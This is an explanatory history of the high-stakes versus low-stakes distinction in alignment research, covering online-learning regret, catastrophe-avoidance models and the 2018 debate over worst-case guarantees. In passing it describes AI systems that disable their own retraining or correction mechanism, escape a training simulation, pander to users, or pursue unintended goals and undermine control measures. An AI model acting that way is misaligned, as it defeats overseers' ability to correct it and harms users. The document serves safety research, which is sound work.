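# Origins of the high-stakes versus low-stakes distinction in alignment writing

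## What is the difference between a high-stakes and a low-stakes failure?

Writers on AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, often classify serious failures by how many actions it takes to cause the damage. In a high-stakes failure, a small number of actions, or a short time, is enough for catastrophe. In a low-stakes setting, no small number of decisions matters much, so only the average behaviour over a long period counts, and any harm builds up through many ordinary decisions. The American researcher Paul Christiano proposed the distinction in roughly this form in a blog post of April 2021. Researchers have since also called the two kinds of failure "concentrated" and "diffuse".

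The UK government's AI Security Institute recently restated the distinction in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes low-stakes alignment as alignment averaged over many actions, where a few misaligned actions cannot cause egregious harm by themselves. High-stakes alignment also has to cover a small number of worst-case actions. "Alignment" has several competing definitions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) gives a common one that mentions goals, values and behaviour, but adds that most current research deals only with behaviour, because scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. A behavioural definition is enough for the distinction between high and low stakes, which concerns how much bad behaviour a deployment can survive.

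### One system, two ways to fail

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to advise its staff on purchasing. The agent answers 10,000 questions a week, 2 per cent of its answers are slightly bad, and each bad answer costs the company £200, so the first week's errors cost £40,000. If reviewers pick out the bad answers and the developer retrains the agent on them every week, halving the error rate each time, the weekly cost falls to £20,000, then £10,000 and so on, and the total never exceeds £80,000. Without retraining, a year of the same errors would cost about £2 million.

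Now suppose the same agent has access to something that lets it ruin the company beyond repair in one step, and that it takes this step once in a million decisions. That error rate is 20,000 times lower than the rate for the purchasing advice, and a test on 10,000 decisions would miss the fault 99 times in 100. Yet over a year of about 520,000 decisions, the chance of ruin is roughly 40 per cent, and the company could not recover by retraining the agent the following week. These figures are invented, but the contrast does not depend on them. A low average error rate helps the company a great deal in the purchasing case and very little in this one.

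Alignment researchers usually have in mind an irreparable act far larger than the end of one firm. In the podcast episode *17 – Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler, who led a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said the aim is to never get AI systems that take control from humanity and leave it unable to recover. He thought more recoverable mistakes might be tolerable at some low rate.

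Buhl and colleagues make the same comparison using three quantities: the system's error rate, the number of actions it takes in a given period, and the smallest number of bad actions that would produce an unacceptable outcome. An agent that takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1 per cent takes about ten bad ones. If an unacceptable outcome requires 500 bad actions, ten are too few to cause it, even if every error is as harmful as it could be, as they pessimistically assume. If one bad action is enough, the same error rate is far too high. Even if the rate were cut to one in a thousand, the agent would still be expected to take one bad action, so small improvements in reliability do not make a high-stakes deployment safe.

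"Low-stakes" therefore describes a deployment, not a model. Buhl and colleagues study an agent that does research tasks inside an AI company, each of which would take a person perhaps one to three weeks. They argue that this deployment is plausibly low-stakes, largely because the agent has few means of affecting the outside world. With wider access, the same model could be in a high-stakes deployment. Buhl and colleagues also concede that the low-stakes claim probably fails for the most dangerous superhuman systems, which seriously limits any safety argument that relies on it.

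### What retraining can and cannot repair

The purchasing example relied on retraining. During training, a system produces outputs, people or programs score them, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores are called the training signal. Retraining repeats this process later, on examples from the system's actual use.

Developers need to retrain because the inputs change. Distributional shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it receives later. Casper and Mindermann give the example of a self-driving car that learned to drive safely among human drivers. It may still be unsafe on streets full of other self-driving cars, because those do not behave exactly as humans do.

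In a low-stakes setting, a shift of this kind does little harm. The system does worse on the unfamiliar inputs for a while, the errors show up in the training signal, the developer retrains, and performance recovers. If the system can do only a little damage before it is retrained, nobody has to foresee the difficult inputs, because the system can learn from them when they arrive. Where a single error is irreversible, the developer has to get the behaviour right in advance, on inputs that nobody has seen. Buhl and colleagues accept that this limits their own argument, which relies on continued training during use to keep the error rate steady. They write that this step fails in a high-stakes context, where they would need some separate guarantee that the system will still behave well under new conditions.

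Ziegler gives another reason in Filan, which is that even a perfect training signal might be very expensive to produce if each judgement means consulting many people or running the AI system many times. A developer could then afford it during training but not for every decision in use, so the trained system would have to be right, or very nearly right, every time on its own. He worried that a very intelligent system with almost any ability to influence the world could cause "irrecoverable catastrophes in small numbers of actions". Cheaper judgement would ease this problem but not remove it. Buhl and colleagues assume that every action in use is evaluated, but this still doesn't protect against an irreversible action, because retraining only changes what the system does afterwards.

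Retraining also requires someone who can tell good work from bad, and the purchasing example assumed that its reviewers could. Scalable oversight is the problem of supplying a reliable training signal for work that humans cannot easily judge unaided. Filan illustrates it with a robot that Amazon hires as chief executive. The company wants to reward decisions that serve its long-run profit, but it can hardly work out which ones do. Ziegler replied that people could judge many such decisions fairly well if they could look years ahead, which they cannot do at the time of training.

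Training on a bad signal can make errors worse. Casper and Mindermann point out that a chatbot trained to say things that users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions, and further training on the same approval would teach it to pander better. If the purchasing agent's reviewers preferred confident answers to correct ones, weekly retraining could make its advice worse. A low-stakes setting gives people time to correct errors, but that time is useful only if someone recognises them.

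An older distinction in alignment research separates outer alignment, which means finding a good training objective, from inner alignment, which means ensuring that the trained model robustly pursues it. The pandering chatbot is an outer failure, because its training rewarded the wrong thing. An inner failure occurs when a model does well on a good objective throughout training but pursues something else in unfamiliar conditions. Buhl and colleagues present Christiano's distinction as an alternative to this older one, though the two partly overlap. Filan asked Ziegler how to classify a system that behaves well in training while holding a different goal. Ziegler called it a mix of high-stakes and low-stakes problems, but mainly high-stakes, saying that a perfect training signal would not rule out such a system, while a poor signal makes one more likely.

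### Small decisions can add up to great harm

"Low-stakes" describes a single decision, so the total harm from many low-stakes decisions can still be large. If ten thousand companies used the purchasing agent and nobody noticed its errors, together they would lose more than £20 billion a year, far more than most firms would lose if they were ruined. Buhl and colleagues write that "some highly consequential deployments might plausibly be low-stakes". Their example is an early, very capable system that does research on how to align its successors. The research as a whole could matter a great deal even if each answer matters very little. They also worry that their method might not catch errors that are harmless individually but harmful in total, and they leave these to further work.

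The same distinction applies to whole societies. Casper and Mindermann list several ways humans could lose control of AI. In some, AI systems actively undermine the measures that restrain them. In another, AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, and no single step need look like a disaster. Taking "low-stakes" to mean "unimportant" would exclude this gradual loss of control.

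The definition of a high-stakes failure mentions both the number of actions and the length of time because one can be large while the other is small. If ten thousand copies of an agent all make the same mistake in one afternoon, they have taken many actions but left no time for retraining. The stakes depend on how much harm the system can do before a correction takes effect, so a deployment can stop being low-stakes just because the developer runs more copies or retrains less often. It also stops being low-stakes if the system can switch off its own retraining, since every later error then goes uncorrected.

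### Two terms with more than one meaning

In alignment writing, a failure is low-stakes if the developer can correct the system before its errors add up to a catastrophe. In ordinary English, any important use of AI is high-stakes, such as medical diagnosis or the running of a power grid. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific assessment, lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice among the failures of current systems. Most people would call a system that gives misleading medical advice high-stakes, because the advice can kill a patient, but in the alignment sense the failure would usually be low-stakes. The errors recur, doctors can report them, and the developer can retrain the system in time.

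The definition that Buhl and colleagues take from Christiano compares the damage possible before retraining with the total value at stake. On that scale a single fatal medical error is low-stakes, however terrible it is for the patient and the family. This classification is uncomfortable because death is irreversible, but irreversible harm to one person is not enough to make a failure high-stakes. Conversely, an agent that does dull office work counts as high-stakes if its access would let it do vast and permanent damage in a few steps. Ordinary reliability problems can also become higher-stakes. Inside Privacy notes the assessment's warning that agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. Having less time to intervene pushes a deployment towards the high-stakes side even if the system makes no more errors than before.

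The term "AI control" has changed meaning over the years this history covers. In *Scalable AI control*, a post from the mid-2010s, Christiano used it to mean getting AI systems to carry out human wishes as well as they can. That is close to what most researchers now call alignment. One of his examples is a system that learns from a reward button the user controls. If the system is a world-class party planner and the user is not, the system is rewarded for a plan that looks good to the user over one that would be good. Today that example would illustrate scalable oversight. Related terms were unsettled enough that Christiano (2016) wrote *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*, a post of 19 November 2016, to distinguish them.

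"AI control" had earlier meant getting a system to do what people want, but from 2023 it also came to mean, more narrowly, keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that laboratories could use control in this newer sense to substantially reduce the risk from early, very useful systems, though not from arbitrarily powerful ones. A textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA distinguishes alignment, which tries to prevent a system's preferences from diverging from human ones, from control, which deals with the consequences if they diverge anyway.

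Some current texts follow neither usage. Casper and Mindermann take "control" from engineering, where it means managing a running system towards a desired outcome, often through feedback, and they include scalable oversight in it. Buhl and colleagues say in a footnote that their own argument could count as control, alignment or a combination of the two. Christiano uses "AI control" in the broad sense throughout his posts of the mid-2010s, where this history begins.

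## How did learning theory first separate average performance from catastrophe?

Learning theory is the part of computer science that proves how well a learning program must perform, and under what assumptions. Christiano came to alignment from that field, and finished a PhD in it in 2017 (Filan, 2021). He also kept a blog, funded by a grant from the Future of Life Institute. In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, he describes it as speculation on the design of safe, efficient AI systems. Two of his posts from the mid-2010s contain the ideas behind the later distinction, though neither uses the words "low-stakes" or "high-stakes". One concerns total performance over a long run of decisions, and the other events that must never happen.

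### What it means to predict well

Christiano wanted to make claims of the form "if we had an AI that did X well, we could build one that does Y well". Reasoning this way about an AI that does not exist yet requires an exact meaning for "well". His mid-2010s post *Online guarantees and AI control*, which has a copy on the website Arbital, uses prediction as its example and defines success by comparison. The system must do about as well as the best predictor in a chosen class, such as all the strategies a living human could carry out. The gap between the system's performance and that of the best predictor is called the regret.

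Christiano compared two guarantees of this kind. Under a batch guarantee, a system trained on enough examples has expected performance almost as good as that of the best fixed rival on a new example from the same distribution. He thought distributional shift made this more or less impossible to use rigorously in practice. Under an online guarantee, the system's total score is close to that of the best fixed rival for any sequence of inputs, regardless of where they come from. He judged this almost as easy to achieve, and a shift in the inputs cannot break it because it already covers every sequence. He also called such models "pretty crude" and admitted that his background might bias him towards them.

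In a standard example from learning theory, a learner is guaranteed to make only a limited number of mistakes on any sequence of questions. The learner starts with a million candidate predictors for a series of yes-or-no questions, one of which is always right. It gives the answer that most of the remaining candidates give, and after each question it drops every candidate that was wrong. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong too, so each mistake at least halves the number left. After 19 mistakes, only the candidate that is always right remains. The learner therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it faces and whoever chooses them.

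Nineteen mistakes in a billion questions is a negligible error rate. But the proof limits only how many mistakes the learner makes, not on which questions. If one question is whether to launch a missile, the learner may get it wrong.

Regret stays so low in this example because each correct answer shows how every candidate would have done. Christiano contrasts this with tasks in which the learner sees only the result of the option it chose, as often happens in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. In such tasks, regret typically grows in proportion to the number of options, because the learner has to try each one. A learner looking for the one lever in a million that gives a reward could fail 999,999 times, and the method is useless if one of the levers is fatal.

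Online regret has another gap, which matters more for catastrophes, because it compares the learner with its rivals on the same sequence of inputs. Christiano distinguishes two versions of the guarantee, according to whether the feedback on a decision may depend on what the learner did, but both hold the sequence of inputs fixed. If a system's action on Monday ruins everything from Tuesday onwards, the rivals it is compared with from Tuesday face the same ruined situation, so the system can have very low regret after destroying nearly all the value.

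### The predictor that earns points

Christiano gives the example of a system known only to predict at least as well as any human strategy. The system can predict some trivial detail far better than people, to whom it looks random. Each time it predicts the detail correctly, it gains a point, which can offset a completely wrong answer when someone consults it on an important decision.

In a hypothetical year, the system makes 10,000 predictions, 50 of which guide important decisions. On 200 trivial predictions, it is right where the best human strategy would have been wrong. It could then get all 50 important predictions wrong, even if the human strategy would have got every one right, and still finish the year 150 correct predictions ahead without ever violating its guarantee.

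Christiano called this behaviour very unnatural and did not expect it from a real system. But he pointed out that the guarantee does not rule it out, so a safety argument that relies only on the guarantee is incomplete. He proposed adding simple modifications of the system to the class of rivals, such as a human who can consult it. In the example, this human would copy the system on trivia, use ordinary judgement for the important decisions, and finish 50 ahead, so a system that had to match the human could not lose that 50.

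He found the remedy "unsatisfying", and it doesn't fully work. It stops the system from offsetting failures on important decisions with gains on trivial ones, but every regret bound lets the system fall somewhat short of its best rival. If the permitted regret is 50 or more, the system can still fail on every important decision.

How much that slack matters depends on how the value is spread across predictions. If all 10,000 predictions matter equally, 50 extra errors lose half a per cent of the total value, but if nearly all the value rests on 50 predictions, the same regret can lose nearly all of it. In 2021 Christiano defined a low-stakes setting by this kind of even spread.

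### Events that must not happen even once

Christiano defines a catastrophe as something that people would refuse to accept even once in *Learning with catastrophes*, which he posted on 28 May 2016 and put on the forum LessWrong in January 2019. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He writes that traditional machine learning typically has no reliable way to avoid such events without strong statistical assumptions, and he proposes a model in which much weaker assumptions are enough.

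An agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript, which records everything the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developer can also consult an oracle, such as a quality-assurance analyst, who judges whether a transcript is catastrophic. The transcripts need not come from real episodes, so training can start before the agent has acted in the world. During a real episode there is no time to consult the oracle, and if the transcript is catastrophic, the agent has failed permanently.

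Christiano measures the probability that an algorithm ever causes a catastrophe separately from the total reward it collects if it does not. Because he never adds the two together, no amount of reward can make up for a catastrophe. He also changes the standard of comparison to the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, so the agent need not match a reckless policy that earns more reward.

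With unlimited access to the oracle, the problem has a simple solution. Take any learning algorithm with an online guarantee and "harden" it before each episode:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and look for a catastrophic transcript.
2. If one turns up, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again.
3. If none turns up, begin the real episode.

Christiano says only that it is easy to prove that this converges if the learner is competent. It converges because of the online guarantee. By assumption, some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, so each catastrophic transcript the search finds counts as a mistake relative to that policy. The guarantee limits the total number of such mistakes on any sequence of cases, even one chosen adversarially, so the search must eventually stop finding them. Step 2 happens at most as many times as it takes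 to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus once per episode. Once the search has covered every possible environment and found no catastrophe, the real environment, which is one of them, cannot produce one either.

This kind of bound gave no protection in the missile question, but it does here because the developer can make the learner use up its mistakes in rehearsal, where they hurt nobody. The argument requires only that the rehearsals include the real episodes, not that they resemble them statistically.

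Christiano pointed out that this requirement makes the method impractical because the search is exponential. If the environment can send the agent one of two signals at each of 100 steps, there are 2^100 possible sequences, or about 10^30. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. He suggested replacing the exhaustive search with an adversary, a second system trained to find situations in which the first one fails, but he thought this approach had serious problems and could not work alone.

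The method also depends on the judge. A powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human, so Christiano wanted the judge to be a team of humans and AI systems more competent than the system in training. Even after separating catastrophes from ordinary errors, he therefore still had to solve scalable oversight to build the judge.

### What if the environment causes the catastrophe?

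The model assumes that some policies are never catastrophic, whatever the environment does. In a comment on the LessWrong copy, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that this is a fairly strong assumption. Suppose that the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, and that the oracle's verdict depends only on what the agent observes. Then for any observation the oracle would label catastrophic, some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does. No policy is safe in that environment, so the hardening loop never ends.

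Shah suggested either limiting what the environment can do or having the oracle judge the agent's actions as well as their results, probably by asking whether the agent could have known that they would lead to something bad. Another commenter, rmoehn, replied that the post already does the second. Christiano marks a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people have a right to expect it to cope with them. Shah answered that he was asking how an oracle could make that judgement in practice. He added that the post should at least have named this as something the oracle must be able to do, and rmoehn agreed.

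A car that obeys the speed limit may still hit a person who falls from a bridge directly in front of it. The outcome is a disaster that no driving policy could have prevented, but none of the car's decisions was catastrophic. The existence of a perfectly safe policy is plausible only if safety is judged by decisions rather than outcomes. This standard weakens the developer's promise, which is now only that the system will not make a decision it should have recognised as catastrophic, not that no catastrophe will happen. Shah thought this closer to "robust corrigibility" than to preventing every catastrophe, where corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept human correction.

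The weaker guarantee, that the agent won't cause a catastrophe itself, is probably the better one to aim for. As rmoehn noted, an agent trained never to let a catastrophe happen would have reason to spend much of its effort predicting and preventing disasters, leaving less for its actual task. Later definitions of high-stakes failure also cover what the system does and exclude harm that would have happened anyway.

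### One payoff for reward and risk

Ryan Carey, a data scientist, joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in September 2016, according to its newsletter that month (MIRI, 2016). The following month he published *Online Learning 2: Bandit learning with catastrophes*, dated 29 October on the LessWrong mirror GreaterWrong (2016). Carey credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, and a footnote cites Christiano's posts on catastrophes and on red teams, which are people or systems that look for another system's failures.

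A bandit problem takes its name from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. The learner faces several options, or arms, with unknown payoffs. In Carey's version the learner first has an exploration phase, in which catastrophic choices do no harm because they happen in simulation or because human overseers merely evaluate them. It then has to settle on one arm for real use. The payoff of arm i on input x is

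M(x, i) = R(x, i) − C(x, i)/τ

where R is the ordinary reward, C is the risk of catastrophe and τ is a very small number that Carey calls the risk tolerance. If τ is one in a million, a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe cancels one unit of reward, and a certain catastrophe costs a million units.

Christiano's two numbers have become one, and τ determines how they are traded off, so enough reward can now outweigh a sufficiently small risk of catastrophe. Someone involved in the work confirmed in the comments that the aim was a specific trade-off between catastrophes and reward, not a catastrophe probability of zero. That is arguably more realistic, since people accept small risks of terrible events whenever they drive. But somebody has to choose τ, and there is no mathematical basis here for choosing it.

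The single payoff also shows why rare disasters are hard to learn about. A standard bandit algorithm needs a number of trials that grows as K(b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ)/ε², where K is the number of arms, b the largest reward, ε the permitted regret and δ the permitted chance of missing that target. With b = 1 and τ at one in a million, the squared term alone is about 10^12. If dangerous inputs are very rare, the learner has to sample a vast number of inputs to encounter any.

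Carey's solution is to search for the dangerous inputs. The learner samples from a guess about which inputs are dangerous for each arm, and it caps the penalty for catastrophe. The guess can be poor, but it must give each dangerous input at least 1/a of its proper weight for some known number a. The squared term then becomes (b + a(ε + b))², which no longer depends on τ. With a = 100 and ε = 0.1, it is about 12,000, some 80 million times smaller than before.

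This is a practical substitute for Christiano's exhaustive search, but only for a developer who already roughly knows where the danger lies. Carey concedes that such a guess may be very hard to find for every arm and every input. He also keeps Christiano's assumption that some option is completely safe. He notes that the scheme fails if the AI system can escape from its simulation during exploration, because any catastrophes it caused would then be real.

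A sequel, *Online Learning 3: Adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, also describes an idea of Taylor's and drops the separate phases. On each of T steps, an adversary sets the rewards and risks, and the learner either explores and earns nothing or acts for real without seeing its payoff. The learner starts with estimates of how often it should check for danger. These must not be too low, and overall they can be too high by at most a constant factor. With such estimates, both the learner's regret and its number of exploration steps are of order T^(5/6), regardless of τ.

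Over a million steps, T^(5/6) is 100,000, ignoring constants. A regret of that size still allows only a tiny risk of catastrophe in this model, because a catastrophe carries a penalty of 1/τ units and the post suggests a τ of around 10^−20. Since the safe arm never scores below zero, the total risk the learner runs cannot exceed τ times the sum of its regret and its rewards, or something like 10^−14. So a bound on total performance can protect against catastrophe if the total penalizes catastrophe heavily enough. Ordinary regret bounds cannot provide this protection, because they grow with the gap between the best and worst possible payoffs and become useless when that gap is 10^20. The sequel avoids this problem only by assuming decent advance estimates of the danger, which it acknowledges would be very difficult to obtain.

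### Learners that ask for help

Christiano and Carey let the learner encounter simulated catastrophes during training. Other researchers have assumed that the learner gets no such training and have let it consult an advisor instead. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed this approach in 2017 under the name delegative reinforcement learning.

Kosoy (2019) explains in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that most known regret bounds for reinforcement learning either split the agent's life into episodes or assume that the environment has no traps, which are situations the agent cannot escape. Her bound needs neither assumption because the agent can occasionally hand a decision to an external advisor. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses about its environment, repeatedly picks one at random according to how probable it now seems, and acts on it, while a separate routine decides which actions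 to delegate. The proof covers only finite sets of states, actions and hypotheses.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, a 2017 post by Kosoy, requires only that the advisor avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of choosing a nearly optimal one. Kosoy defines an action as catastrophic if it loses a definite share of everything the agent could have had, even as the agent becomes more patient and gives more weight to the future. Wasting a day is not catastrophic, because that loss shrinks to nothing relative to an endless future. This is a neat definition because the environment determines which errors are irreparable, so it needs neither an oracle to identify them nor an exchange rate between catastrophes and ordinary losses.

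Kosoy called her own assumption unrealistic for human advisors. She also pointed out that an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe is of no use for modelling what ultimately interested her, using AI to prevent catastrophes. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, from November 2017, gives the example of a world where somebody may build a hostile AI at any time. Every delay then carries some probability of permanent loss, so the advisor counts as sane only if they already respond optimally to the threat.

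Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, studied the problem in a form closer to online learning. Their paper first appeared in February 2024 as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help*, and they later retitled it *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error, and argue that nearly all of learning theory assumes that "no single mistake is too costly".

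In their model, the payoff of each decision is the probability that it avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe across all T decisions. It never sees the payoffs and can only ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own, on the same inputs.

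Keeping the product of an agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe on each decision high is much harder than keeping their sum high. Standard online learning asks for sublinear regret, meaning that average regret per decision goes to zero. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe on each of a million decisions might look respectable by that standard, but its chance of surviving all of them is effectively zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore require subconstant regret, meaning that total regret must also go to zero as the number of decisions, T, grows.

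The first proof shows that, in general, an agent cannot guarantee low regret if it asks a mentor for help on only a vanishing share of its decisions. In the counterexample, the possible inputs fall into many small regions, each with its own safe action, so advice about one region reveals nothing about the others. The agent never gets advice on most regions and has to guess. In the worst case its regret approaches 1, the maximum, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

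The positive result, as the version of January 2025 gives it, requires two things. One is local generalisation: if the agent copies what the mentor did on a similar input, the loss of safety is at most L times the distance between the two inputs. The other is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for ordinary online learning. Its complexity, by one of two standard measures (the Littlestone or the VC dimension), must be a finite number d, and with the VC dimension the inputs must also be "σ-smooth", so that an adversary cannot concentrate them on rare pathological cases. The algorithm mostly follows a standard online learner, asks for help at random now and then, and also asks whenever an input is too far from anything it has had relevant advice on. The standard learner keeps mistakes few, and the questions about unfamiliar inputs keep each mistake cheap. For two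 possible actions and inputs with n dimensions, the expected regret is at most of order

(dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

and the expected number of questions at most of order

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ)

where D is the greatest distance between any two inputs. (The σ plays no part under the Littlestone condition.) An appendix extends the result to more than two actions.

These bounds show little more than that the goal is achievable. Over a million decisions with one-dimensional inputs, considering only the powers of T, the regret factor is 0.01 and the agent asks 100,000 questions. With ten dimensions, the factor is about 0.5 and the agent asks about 720,000 questions. Lowering the factor to 0.01 would then take 10^42 decisions. Real performance could be better, since these are upper limits, but the inputs to a modern AI system have far more than ten dimensions.

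An agent can also avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, address this in Markov decision processes, the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which each action affects what situation comes next. They prove that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in roughly the earlier sense, with few enough questions, has a total shortfall in reward of at most (T + 1) times its worst-case safety regret. The safety regret limits how far the agent's situation can drift from the mentor's at any moment, so the agent loses at most that much on each of T steps through being in worse situations, and at most that much again in total through choosing worse actions. With the 2024 algorithm, the shortfall is of order

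(dL/σ) · T^(2n/(2n+1)) · log T

and the number of questions stays as before. The average shortfall per step therefore goes to zero. They believe that this is the first such guarantee for Markov decision processes in general, including those with irreversible costs.

Online regret compares an agent with alternatives that start from whatever situation the agent has already created, so an agent that causes a catastrophe is judged only against what could be done afterward. Plaut and colleagues fix this by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point. An agent that wrecks its own future is then compared with the future the mentor would have had. Their guarantee is still only as good as the mentor. It also assumes that the mentor's actions have similar results in similar situations, and the algorithm has to measure exactly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues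 compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

They also distinguish their result from Kosoy's. Her bound describes how regret depends on the agent's patience and does not imply that the average regret per step goes to zero over time. It is still partly an open question whether the agent needs a mentor at all. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has nobody to ask but can decline to act and receive a reward of zero.

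Only Carey's post is documented as drawing on Christiano's work. Kosoy was writing in the same place at the same time (GreaterWrong lists a post of hers nine days before Carey's) and may well have read Christiano, but her 2017 post on the sane advisor does not mention him. Both papers by Plaut and his co-authors cite Kosoy's 2019 paper, and neither reference list has an entry under Christiano's name. Researchers in online learning had assumed for decades that mistakes are tolerable, and anyone who applied online learning in dangerous settings would have run into that assumption without Christiano's help.

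## Can avoiding catastrophe be treated apart from ordinary errors? The dispute of 2018

On 1 February 2018 Christiano published a post on techniques for improving AI systems' worst-case performance. His 2016 model had defined catastrophes as separate from reward. In the 2018 post he considered how developers might train a real system to avoid catastrophes. Over the following months, his critics questioned whether catastrophes could be separated from reward at all.

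Christiano began with the possibility that a powerful system could do irreversible damage quickly. Even if a developer knows that the system does well on average over its training inputs, it can still receive new kinds of input, or fail with some small probability on familiar ones. He wanted assurance that even then it would never fail too badly. He thought the difficulty of getting this assurance was one of the most likely reasons that "prosaic" alignment, the alignment of AI built without fundamentally new ideas, might prove impossible. He wrote as an outsider who did not work on the techniques himself.

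### Benign and malign failures

Christiano narrowed the problem by separating benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system performs badly because it meets a situation it cannot handle. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit the weakness. In a malign failure, the system still acts competently but pursues a goal nobody intended. For example, a purchasing agent fails benignly if it misreads an unfamiliar invoice and orders 10,000 desks. The failure would be malign if the agent skilfully steered contracts towards a supplier that will give it more computing power.

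Christiano compared benign failures to gaps in physical or computer security, which create openings for destructive conflict but do not systematically work against human values. He wrote that benign failures could still threaten humanity's existence "when combined with high-stakes situations", just as human incompetence could. He used the phrase in passing, and "high-stakes" describes the circumstances in which a system fails, not a type of failure. He thought it was neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in every case. He worried more about malign failures because they are dangerous even without some other weapon or crisis, but he also thought they were less likely and might be avoidable even in the worst case.

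This contrast does not match the later one between high and low stakes. A confused system that controls a missile can cause a catastrophe in one step without any bad purpose, while a system with a bad purpose may do only minor harm if its access is narrow and its developer soon retrains it.

Christiano admitted that the boundary between benign and malign can blur. Suppose a system predicts what someone wants and then searches every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search will favour strategies that exploit the error, and the system will competently pursue the wrong goal. He hoped to avoid this by aiming for corrigible systems, which accept correction and so do not need a perfect account of what people want. He called this hope highly speculative.

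### Searching for failures in advance

As in 2016, Christiano wanted an overseer more capable than the model in training. He hoped to create one by amplification, which means combining many copies or longer runs of an existing system into a more capable whole. If such an overseer can recognise a catastrophic output, the developer's goal becomes concrete: find a model that never produces one. Christiano listed three families of technique:

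- Adversarial training, which he had already suggested in 2016, trains the model on the failures that an adversary finds.
- Verification looks for a proof that no input makes the model behave badly.
- Transparency means examining the model's internal workings for signs of how it would act under other conditions.

None of them came close to a guarantee. To illustrate the problem with adversarial training, Christiano supposed that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. The 30th would then take about 34 years and the 40th about 35,000. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so a system in use will fail in ways the search never found.

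Christiano's argument about transparency gives a reason to treat malign failures separately. Training can make a part of a model intelligent only if that part does something during training. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it must use machinery that was already active on the training inputs, where a developer can look for it. A benign failure requires no such machinery. One commenter took this to assume that AI systems would not generalise well beyond their training data. Christiano replied that he was claiming only that whatever is intelligent in a model's behaviour on new inputs must have done something on the training inputs. This claim is plausible, but a developer who can inspect the machinery still has to understand it.

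The commenter also doubted that anyone could know they had found every failure, and suspected that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more checks than training. One reply was that the number of checks depends on what the developer wants to guarantee. If the property is easy for a model to have and the main task is hard, checking the property might add little work. The commenter agreed that the number of checks was not clearly an obstacle. In the next dispute, Christiano relied heavily on the same idea, that avoiding catastrophe might be an easy property for a model to have.

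### Wrong details and irrecoverable failures

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), published on 1 July, answered common questions about Christiano's plan for building very capable assistants that only try to help their operators. Christiano had asked for corrections to earlier drafts and endorsed the published version as a reasonable account of his views.

One question is whether such an assistant would get many details of human values wrong. Zhu answers that wrong details do little harm as long as the assistant causes no major catastrophe. Catastrophes such as nuclear war are obvious, and people would clearly disapprove of actions that lead to them. The next objection is that subtle mistakes might add up to a catastrophe. Zhu replies that human mistakes might too, and that the plan requires only that the assistant not try to cause one. How well it avoids catastrophe is then more a question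 of capability than of alignment.

That reply limits what alignment has to achieve, but the danger remains. A nuclear war is obvious once it starts, but each decision that leads to it over several years may look reasonable, so an overseer who would certainly disapprove of the war could approve them all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged the plan in the comments on the FAQ. He pointed to adversarial examples, which are inputs with slight alterations that cause a model to make errors. They show that a trained model can fail on inputs that look typical of its training data. He expected the same kind of failure when a system's own powerful search produced unusual inputs.

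Christiano granted that models fail on unfamiliar inputs but did not think this was the main difficulty. A developer can retrain the model on the new inputs, including strange ones that the system itself generates, and repeat until its performance settles. He thought the evidence so far was consistent with neural networks achieving an online regret bound in practice, even if nobody had proved one. He considered the problem harder when even a few errors are too many. His example is a model that fails on a new kind of input by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it.

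In the same exchange he defined a catastrophic failure as one from which we could never recover, even if it happened in the laboratory. This is narrower than his 2016 definition, which covered a speeding car that hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian's death is irreversible, but society survives it and the manufacturer can still fix the car, so it would hardly count as catastrophic in the 2018 sense.

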